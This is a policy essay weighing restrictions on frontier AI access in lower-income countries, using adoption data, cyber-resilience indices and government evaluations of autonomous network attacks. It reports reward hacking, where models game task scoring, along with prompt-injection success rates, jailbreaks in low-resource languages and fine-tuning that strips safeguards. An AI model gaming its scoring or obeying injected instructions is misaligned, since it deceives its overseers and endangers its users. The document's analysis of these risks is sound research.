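# Restricting access to capable AI in lower-income countries: the case for and against

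## What is being claimed, and what would restricting access mean?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These models write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The companies decide who may use each model and on what terms, and governments sometimes decide for them. People disagree about how these decisions affect lower-income countries, meaning those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, which range from the Democratic Republic of Congo to India and Brazil. Some writers on AI governance argue for caution because a powerful model with weak safeguards will do the most harm where people are least able to defend themselves and recover. Others argue that withholding models sets back health, learning and income in those countries, leaves the people who protect their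 computer systems without tools, and rarely stops attackers.

The original case for caution is a warning about broadly capable, easily obtained and unsecured AI arriving too early in developing regions. It starts from a forecast that in 2030 most of the developing world will still lack the institutions it would need to adapt to such systems. This leads to two claims. The first is that better defences in the countries that build frontier models don't stop people misusing those models elsewhere, so they don't justify unrestricted release. The second is that severe harm might result if regulators and companies base their release rules on what rich countries can withstand and ignore countries that can't put up the same protections.

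The claim about defences is close to a truism. A patch to widely used software protects anyone who installs it, in Kinshasa as much as in Berlin, but hospitals and competent regulators are much harder to copy. The claim about severe harm is the one that needs evidence, and the argument's proponents more or less admit this. They call their beliefs tentative, allow that the benefits may outweigh the risks in some cases, and expect advanced AI to bring the developing world large gains, perhaps enough growth to free some countries from dependence on outside powers. They don't propose a regional ban. Most of their proposals would build up defences in poorer countries, and slowing the spread of models appears near the end, as a way to gain time. A forum post with a related thesis, *ai enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, is less guarded. It places the danger in countries that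 use frontier AI without producing it, on the grounds that guardrails in the producing countries don't reach them.

### The idea behind the argument: societal adaptation

The case for caution is a reply to the optimistic idea that society can adapt to advanced AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it diffuses (becomes available to various users), one of them uses it dangerously, this causes some initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most work on the risks of advanced AI acts on development and diffusion, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later steps.

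Their running example is spear phishing, where a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails tailored to particular employees, hoping to get into an arms manufacturer's systems. The company can *avoid* the attack by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can still *remedy* the harm if it has planted misleading documents on its servers, because buyers then can't trust the stolen files.

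Bernardi and colleagues think stopping dangerous models from spreading gets harder every year. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Safeguards also fail, and some developers release models without any. Even a safeguard that works can block legitimate use, since a filter that withholds virology from a would-be bioterrorist also withholds it from medical students.

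*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a co-author of the paper, draws a comparison with cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles through much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars were no slower, but they had seat belts and crumple zones, governments enforced speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving changed.

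The comparison with a speed limit is good, but it also shows the difficulty, because somebody has to enforce the limit. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly spot risks, choose responses, put them in place and check whether they worked. They say this depends on technical, financial and institutional capacity. The case for caution depends on which countries have that capacity.

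The idea has since become central to the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda, citing the growth of misuse that prevention had failed to stop. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI, and noted that the right measures vary with geography, language and income. So the claim that rich countries are resilient and poor ones aren't compares two things that nobody has measured well. That should lower confidence in both the forecast about 2030 and the rich countries' defences.

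### Three meanings of "unsecured"

People in this debate use "unsecured" for several problems. Most often they mean a model whose safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful tasks) are absent, weak or removable by the user. Sometimes they mean that a company guards its model poorly, so a thief could copy the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. And sometimes they mean that a society lacks security because its hospitals and banks run on systems that nobody monitors.

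The case for caution is about safeguards. In this argument, an unsecured model is a capable one that will do what a criminal asks, or that a criminal can alter until it does. Theft is one way to obtain such a model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. Weights have leaked, however. In 2023, the weights for Llama, a model that Meta was giving to researchers on request, appeared online within a week. The argument also rests on the premise that an unsecured model might do more damage in undefended societies, but a society's defences don't determine whether the model itself is unsecured.

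It matters whether someone is concerned about theft, open release or misuse, because these problems need largely different fixes. Better security at a data centre would not stop a developer from giving its model away, or a fraudster from finding a wording that gets past the model's filters.

### Open-weight and hosted models

How much a developer can do about safeguards after release depends on whether users hold the model's weights. Users of a hosted model don't hold them, and instead send requests to servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company and receive the model's answers. The operator can watch for abuse, limit how much any account uses, close accounts, and fix a flaw for everyone at once. It can also refuse service to whole countries. *Structured access* (2022), an early statement of the thinking behind this arrangement, focuses on how developers should structure access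 to the technology and treats what to publish or conceal as secondary. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

An open-weight model is one that anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. After release, the developer can't see what happens to it or recall it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) review the usual controls and find that most of them require users to reach the model through the developer. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain after release, and these are often fragile. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can even get the model to write the examples. One competent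 team can also strip the safeguards and publish the result, so criminals who lack the skill to do this can still use the altered model.

Developers can take some precautions beforehand. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the most robust. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added later. The computing power and expertise needed to run the largest open-weight models also limit misuse, and for now concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors.

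Users also get around the safeguards of hosted models, and where a company lets customers retrain its model on their own data, the retraining can override those safeguards. But the operator of a hosted model can respond to misuse it detects.

Open weights are dangerous for the same reason they are useful to lower-income countries. Few of these countries can train a frontier model, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that they can download a smaller version of someone else's, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs, with no foreign company able to switch it off. Any release of weights that gives users this freedom also lets them delete the safeguards.

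### What "restriction" could mean

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a system's benefits and risks depend heavily on what access people get and who gets it. "Restricting access" covers at least three policies that differ on both points. Under *universal delay*, a developer withholds a model from everyone until a stated condition is met. *Regional restriction* denies or limits access to a model based on the user's country or nationality. Under *vetted access*, only users who pass a check of their identity and purpose can use the model, or its riskier abilities.

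The people who might want GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from Z.AI, include the national computer emergency team in Kinshasa, a start-up in Bengaluru hoping to adapt it to a regional language, and a fraud ring that could be anywhere.

Suppose Z.AI delays GLM-5.3 for everyone until tests show that its safeguards survive tampering. Users in lower-income countries go without it, and so do users in Shanghai and London. Each loses the difference between GLM-5.3 and the best model they can already get, which may be large or small. The loss is temporary because rivals keep improving their own models. *The Singapore Consensus* put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so one company's delay probably holds back access to this level of capability by months, unless other companies wait too.

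Suppose that Z.AI offers the model only through its own servers and refuses accounts from Congo. The team in Kinshasa loses a tool for finding holes in its own systems. Bengaluru loses nothing, and neither does the fraud ring if it is outside Congo. The ring can still attack Congolese banks, so denying a country access to a model does not stop the model from affecting that country. The policy also works only while the model is available solely through Z.AI's servers, since anyone who can download the weights can carry them across a border. Restricting an open-weight model by region therefore amounts to not publishing its weights anywhere.

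With vetted access, the fraud ring fails the check unless it deceives the reviewers. The emergency team passes if it knows to apply and someone at Z.AI can confirm its identity. The start-up has a harmless purpose but no track record, so it may wait a long time or get a version it can't adapt. The people who lose out are those unknown to the company doing the checking, and many of them will be in poorer countries even if the rules don't mention countries.

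Real releases mix these. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend because it gives society time to adapt. Once the weights are published, everyone has them, including the fraud ring, so the value of staged release to Kinshasa depends on what the city could do before then.

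Evidence that regional blocks fail would not show that vetting fails too, and a short universal delay could be justified even if a long one would do too much harm. The case for caution best supports delay and vetting. Those who make it worry that a model will reach insurgents or criminals in a fragile state, and blocking that state's law-abiding users does little to prevent this.

### Which countries?

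Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be acceptable in one society and too risky in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb at the time of release. A company that hosts its model could in principle decide access country by country. Open weights become available everywhere at once, so somebody has to choose which country's resilience to use as the standard for release. If it's the least resilient country's, very few models will ever qualify for open release.

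The term "developing regions" is too imprecise to help with that choice. The argument's proponents contrast India, where they are sure some adaptation would work, with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where they are much more sceptical. They also suggest that some places may have so few people with technical skills that there would be almost no local misuse, even though a cyberattack would do severe damage there. "Global South" is no more precise. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) treats it more as a sanitised label for regions that have long held a weak position in the world economy than as a geographical category.

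A better approach would assess each country separately. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a country's vulnerability (the conditions that expose it to harm), coping capacity (what it can do straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (the policies that reduce risk over the longer run). The suggested indicators include how quickly organisations install security patches, tax revenue as a share of GDP, and the number of GitHub users as a proxy for the supply of security professionals. Reliance on digital services counts towards vulnerability, so countries needn't fall into a single order from safe to unsafe. India, for example, has far more engineers than Congo but also far more digital services that an attacker could shut down.

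A government that wanted to restrict models by country would need scores like these, which don't exist yet. Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on one country, Australia, and didn't attempt an overall score. They found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and without a baseline they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough.

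## Which AI do people in lower-income countries use, and how well is it secured?

The downsides of a restriction depend on who uses AI now and how they get it, while its benefits depend on whether the models available to them are really unsecured.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the other reports in that series provide the widest set of estimates. By these estimates, 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, which roughly matches the lower-income countries. In the second quarter, the world figure rose to 18.8%, with 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

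AI use grew by roughly a quarter in both the Global North and the Global South between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so lower-income countries are taking up AI about as fast as rich ones, from a lower start. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start of that period, and about 1.78 times as likely at the end. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is right in percentage points, since the difference grew from 9.8 points to 12.6.

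The averages hide large differences between countries. The table below combines Microsoft's second-quarter estimates for South-East Asia, reported in VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*, with its first-quarter estimates for Africa, reported in iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption*.

| Country | People aged 15 to 64 who used AI | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
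| Singapore (for comparison) | 64.3% | second |
| Vietnam | 27.9% | second |
| South Africa | 23.1% | first |
| Philippines | 20.7% | second |
| Indonesia | 14.8% | second |
| Egypt | 14.8% | first |
| Thailand | 13.4% | second |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | first |
| Kenya | 8.7% | first |

Rates of use in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia are all below 8%. Vietnam is poorer than Thailand, but its rate is about twice as high and nearly matches the average for the North, so income explains only part of the pattern.

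These numbers are less precise than they look. Microsoft starts from anonymised records of activity on its own products and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* points out that the records come mainly from Windows computers and from products such as Bing and Copilot, with partial coverage of Apple machines. They are a poor basis for estimating AI use in countries where most people go online by phone. Anyone who visits one of 19 AI tools even once counts as a user, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, so the figures don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from people who work with one all day. Microsoft also leaves out some newer services. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that the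 next edition will cover more of them, and that this should raise the figure for China in particular.

Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's figure of 8.7% with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate of any country surveyed. The survey leaves out people who are offline, but if that explained the whole gap, fewer than one Kenyan in ten would be online, and far more are. My best guess is that the rest of the gap arises because people who answer online surveys are keener on technology than other Kenyans, and because Microsoft's data miss a lot of AI use on phones.

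The true share is probably well above 8.7% and well below 97.5%. Microsoft's series is more useful for tracking a country over time than for counting its users.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a narrower index. It compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) gives a later score of 0.28 for India, which placed it 98th of 116 countries. *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026) gives a newer score of 4.19 for Singapore.

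The index covers only Claude, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek scores low however much AI they use. Its scores are also per head, so they don't show total use. Anthropic found that India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, even though it ranks near the bottom of the index. Blocking India would therefore cut off more Claude use than blocking any other country except the US.

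### How people get access

Many people use a hosted chatbot. In Vietnam, more than 160,000 school and university students a month use a feature of Google's Gemini to revise for exams, according to VietNamNet, and 89% of the prompts Gemini receives there are in Vietnamese. Across the Global South, the share of AI use that goes to self-study and building skills is 29% above the world average.

Organisations more often get AI as part of something else they buy. In Capital FM's *AI: Revolution or hype?*, James Turuthi, who chairs an association of Kenyan technology providers, estimates that only about one in ten Kenyan organisations develop AI in-house. Most of the others rely on vendors, cloud platforms or features in software they already had. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result, but if it's roughly right, most Kenyan organisations depend on a supplier that can monitor their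 use and cut it off. Some may not know whose model they are using.

Open-weight models matter most to the minority of users who are developers. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) argues that African developers choose models based on cost, hardware requirements and how freely they can adapt them. Many have turned to Chinese open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi, because the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they host themselves.

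Munga's best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan model that handles several languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, a Chinese model, but used Google's open-weight Gemma family for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train and needed less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and could learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better.

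It is harder to estimate how many people in lower-income countries use Qwen. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models. These counts are good evidence that developers like Qwen. But they are worldwide, and a derivative may have thousands of users or none, so they are weak evidence of how many people in Kampala or Lagos use it.

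### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones in cyber capabilities, which matter a good deal to the case for caution. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026, on a set of narrow tasks, and matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks against simulated networks. Its lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

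The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the 70 narrow tasks range from work for non-specialists to expert problems in areas such as cryptography. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, since they come from fewer scenarios, and the networks had no active defenders. But AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for the tests, so they may be somewhat better than they looked.

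Z.AI has since released GLM-5.3, and the best hosted models have improved too, so the gap could now be wider or narrower. A few months is still a useful working estimate of how long withholding a hosted model keeps similar cyber ability from attackers. AISI concludes that defenders have less time to prepare.

The lag applies to the largest open-weight models, which need expensive servers. A model small enough for a phone in Uganda is surely further behind. A well-funded criminal group can therefore get closer to the frontier than most of the local developers who benefit so much from open weights.

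### How well the safeguards hold

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison by the security company Gray Swan. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 tests, including 12 new ones introduced with the chipmaker Nvidia. The tests deal with cybersecurity, data protection, bias and other matters.

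Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results for prompt injection, where someone slips instructions into the material a model is working on to change its behaviour. These attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% of the time against Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon. However, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%), both also hosted, had the highest rates of reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task without doing the task. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%.

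Neither test bears directly on the case for caution, which is about users who mean harm. A model can resist hijacking by strangers and still do whatever its own user asks. Prompt injection mostly endangers the user, so a Nairobi insurer that lets an AI agent read its incoming email should care a lot about the difference between 2% and 65%, and has a good reason to prefer a well-defended hosted model.

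The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are less safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best hosted models on capability but far behind on safety. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found open-weight and proprietary models about equally safe across a broad range, except on biological risks, where open-weight models scored notably lower. These results are compatible because the first is about one leading model, while the second covers a whole field that includes many mediocre hosted models.

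I doubt the disagreement matters much for determined attackers.

 

These scores describe models as their developers released them, with safeguards in place. A good refusal score for an open-weight model is reassuring about ordinary users, including teenagers and people who are just curious. But a competent criminal can remove the safeguards, so the risk from that user depends on the model's capabilities.

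This is equally true of American and Chinese models, and an American company has the worst prompt-injection score above. A government might have other reasons to steer its developers from Qwen to Gemma, but doing so wouldn't prevent misuse.

### Safeguards in less-resourced languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other widely written languages, and it works less well in others. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 complied with many harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English. The same year, a team from Alibaba's research arm found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text, including Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot of it.

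In a later joint exercise led by Singapore, national AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The tests covered requests involving violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as attempts to get round the safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers alongside human reviewers also varied by both, so an automated test in Telugu may miss failures that a Telugu speaker would catch.

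Those models are all old now, and their failure rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or GLM-5.3. Models have clearly become more capable since then. Microsoft points to rising scores on a benchmark that asks the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and credits better language support for part of the recent growth in Asia. But a model that understands a question in Swahili won't necessarily refuse a harmful one. If a model's ability in a language improves faster than its safeguards do, it becomes more useful to fraudsters who speak that language as well as to students.

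Local adaptation makes securing models more difficult. When a small team retrains an open-weight model for Ugandan languages, that team becomes responsible for checking whether the model still refuses the requests it should. The team probably has less money and fewer ready-made tests for this than the original developer.

Blocking a country's access would be an odd response to these problems, because Swahili speakers are best placed to find and report failures in Swahili.

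### Electricity, connections and devices

Gaps in basic infrastructure currently limit AI use in lower-income countries more than any developer's restrictions do. According to Microsoft, 88.9% of people in the Global South have electricity, 65.7% have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 98.1%, 90.1% and 70.1% in the Global North.

Dividing AI users by people online gives a usage rate of about 23% in the South and 31% in the North. If the South had the North's internet access and 23% of its internet users still used AI, about 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15.4%, which would close nearly half the gap. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of internet access, because the people who come online last tend to be the poorest and because Microsoft already uses internet access to build its estimates.

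Devices also limit which AI people can use. A hosted chatbot runs on a cheap phone because the model is on a distant server, but it needs a connection and uses data for every question. A model on the phone itself works offline, but it needs a phone with enough memory and processing power, which costs more. For poor users, open weights therefore mostly shift the cost of access from data to hardware. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies concentrate on "small AI", meaning affordable models for particular tasks that suit local languages and needs.

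These obstacles hinder local fraudsters as much as local nurses, so they probably limit local misuse in the poorest countries for now. That protection will weaken as more people get online. It doesn't extend to attacks from abroad, because foreign attackers have their own electricity, hardware and connections. They can target a bank or ministry that is online even in a country where most people are not.

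## Why might the same model do more harm where defences are weak?

An attacker abroad can reach a bank in Kinshasa about as easily as a bank in London. Those who argue for caution expect the attack to do more damage in Kinshasa. They argue that a capable model lets attackers try more often and with better methods, that more of those attempts succeed where software is out of date and nobody watches the network, and that each success takes longer to repair where specialists and money are scarce. A country's expected loss is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success. Each attack that a model adds therefore causes a larger expected loss in a country where attacks succeed more often and do more damage when they succeed.

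Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports the first step. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November 2026 that the number of incidents might soon rise as never before. According to the Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he explained that AI lets people find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, but hasn't created new ways to attack. NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* fit this explanation. They show that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: through a flaw in an application open to the internet, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Defenders have known about all four for decades. If AI mainly speeds up the search for old weaknesses, it will do the most harm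 to whoever has left the most of them unfixed.

But Horne was talking about Britain, where he thinks too many organisations have spent decades "doing tech on the cheap". Rich countries have plenty of weak networks too. So the argument holds only if the gap in defences between countries is large and matters more once attackers have better models.

### A worked example

In an invented example, Country A is rich, puts most of its services online and defends them fairly well. Country B is poorer, has less online and defends it badly. A new model then triples the number of serious attacks on each country. Only organisations in A get new defensive tools, which halve the share of attacks that succeed there.

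| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks in a year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Cost of each, including recovery | $1m | $1m | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Total loss | $20m | $30m | $24m | $72m |

A's losses rise by half, while B's triple. If A's economy is ten times the size of B's, B's losses as a share of output rise from 12 to 24 times A's.

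Weak defences explain only part of the extra harm in B. Before the model arrives, an average attack costs A $20,000 and B $120,000, so each extra attack does six times as much damage in B, which is the basic vulnerability argument. But if neither country got new tools, losses would triple in both, to $60m in A and $72m in B, and B would be no worse off relative to A than before. B's losses grow relative to A's because only A gets the tools. If B had them too, its loss would be $36m instead of $72m.

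The example supports delaying the model, since B's losses would have stayed at $24m without it. It also supports spreading the model, since B would save $36m with A's tools. A rule that denies the model to people in B serves neither aim. If the attackers live elsewhere, B still loses $72m, and its defenders are less likely to get the tools.

The least certain assumption is that attacks triple in both countries. Criminals might use a new model mostly against A, where there is more to steal. But that preference would have to be strong to protect B, because B's loss reaches A's $30m at 250 attacks, only a quarter more than before.

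Access to the tools would also vary within both A and B. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* reports that in October 2025 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted that some British organisations would use AI well for defence but a "whole swathe" of the economy would be unable to. A large bank in Lagos may resemble A more closely than a small manufacturer in Birmingham does.

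### What resilience depends on

Proponents of caution think a society needs several things before it can adapt to powerful AI. Somebody has to monitor how people use AI systems and collect reports of incidents. Hospitals, transport and emergency services need technical staff, or the money to hire a company that has them. To withstand a biological attack, a country needs sanitation, vaccination and a way to supply essential goods during a quarantine. Its government also needs contacts at the leading AI companies who can help at short notice, and competent, trusted institutions with clearly divided responsibilities. Most of these things aren't technologies, so proponents doubt that anyone can build them quickly.

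The best international data are on national computer incident response teams, which monitor threats and help organisations respond to attacks. In the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, 89% of high-income countries had such a team, compared with 70% of upper-middle-income, 67% of lower-middle-income and 46% of low-income countries. The gap with high-income countries was about twice as large for low-income countries as for middle-income ones. More than half of low-income countries had no national team to coordinate the response to an incident.

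These figures probably understate the gap, because the index records whether a measure exists, not how good it is. For example, a few people with no night shift can count as a national team. The data are also getting old, as ITU collected them in 2023 and 2024, and its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) puts the next edition in late 2027.

Technical staff are harder to count. ITU's *Countries strengthening cybersecurity efforts, but increased action still required* (2024) describes shortages of skills, staff, equipment and money in every region, and reports that 123 countries train cybersecurity professionals, up from 105 in 2021. It would be more useful to know how many trained people stay in the country and what they get done.

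Adoption of DNSSEC is one rough indicator of whether providers put available defences in place. The standard lets a computer check that the internet address it receives for a website is genuine. By late 2023, 0.43% of providers in Africa had adopted it and 1.52% in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 11.28% in Europe. Wealth alone doesn't explain these differences, because the figure was 13.13% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of mostly middle-income former Soviet countries. Evidently a region can get ahead of richer ones on a particular defence if its providers make the effort. Europe's higher rate is also weak evidence that Europe is secure, since nearly nine in ten providers there had not adopted the standard.

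Defences in many lower-income countries are still weak, but they are improving. ITU found that Africa had improved more than any other region since 2021, and that the average least developed country had reached the level many other developing countries were at three years earlier. This is only weak evidence against the forecast that most of the developing world will still lack the necessary institutions in 2030, because passing a law or founding an agency is quicker than making it effective.

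There is no comparable index for trust in institutions or for contacts with AI companies. Health systems are a special case because the damage from a biological attack wouldn't stay where defences were weak. If hackers shut down a hospital in B, the patients who suffer are in B, but an outbreak that B can't contain may reach A within weeks. Rich countries therefore have a much stronger selfish reason to care about B's clinics than about its banks.

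### Why the IMF expects unequal exposure

Economists at the International Monetary Fund make the vulnerability argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses "emerging market and developing economies", a group that mostly overlaps with lower-income countries. Banks in these economies use the same cloud services, operating systems and open-source software as banks in New York, so they share the same flaws. AI makes it more likely that attackers will find such a flaw and use it against many institutions at once.

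Banks and regulators in poorer countries are less able to respond to the same threat because they have fewer defensive resources, less capacity for supervision and less access to the most advanced defensive tools. Even if a software company sends a patch to every customer on the same day, a bank without the staff to install it stays exposed for longer. Banks in these countries also rely more on small vendors for custom-built software, and small vendors tend to be slow to fix it.

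Faster attacks make all this worse. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers who had broken into one machine in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move to others on the same network, 65% less than the year before. A bank with nobody on duty at night would not discover a break-in until morning, by which time the attackers could have reached many of its other machines.

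They also say, however, that AI is less effective against custom-built systems. It's hard to know how reassuring this is, because elsewhere in the same note they warn that advanced models can find flaws in old and specialised code, including code in programming languages that few human attackers know. Obscure software may well be safer today, but only because of a weakness in the models, and developers are working hard to remove such weaknesses.

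Attackers may also seek out countries with weaker defences. IMF staff warned in May 2026 that this might leave emerging and developing countries disproportionately exposed, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026). If this happened in the example above, attacks on B would more than triple, because A's new tools would push some attackers towards B.

The IMF's economists explain how poorer countries "may" or "could" lose more, without estimating how much more. Their mechanisms are plausible, and most security professionals would probably accept them, but we can't use them to work out whether B's multiple is 1.2 or 12.

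The IMF authors also draw a different conclusion from those who would slow the spread of models. They think developers' restrictions are useful but that governments can't rely on containment, because capabilities spread. For poorer countries, they recommend better threat intelligence, more technical assistance and closer attention to the vendors that supply the financial system. Since computing power is scarce there, they would first use it to run frontier AI that looks for flaws in those vendors' software. Someone could accept their diagnosis and still want more AI in poorer countries.

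### How much time good defences buy

Defences can be worth having even if a better model will eventually beat them, because they delay successful attacks. AISI's tests, in which models try to take over simulated company networks without human help, give a rough idea of how long that delay might be.

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that AISI also used to compare open-weight and hosted models, takes place on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access to them, but couldn't say whether it could successfully attack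 well-defended ones.

AISI then built a series of harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its network has three separate domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. AISI didn't plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

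AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the simulated network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

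The two reports came out less than eight months apart, which suggests that hardening a weak network gave a defender at most about eight months of extra time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats that are good reasons not to take that number too literally. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' protections for login credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company. A badly configured router also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the test shows what they can do inside a network but little about how they would get in.

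All of these made the attack easier, and a real company with similar controls and an alert security team might resist for much longer. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

Most organisations in lower-income countries probably have networks more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy, and so do many in Britain. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

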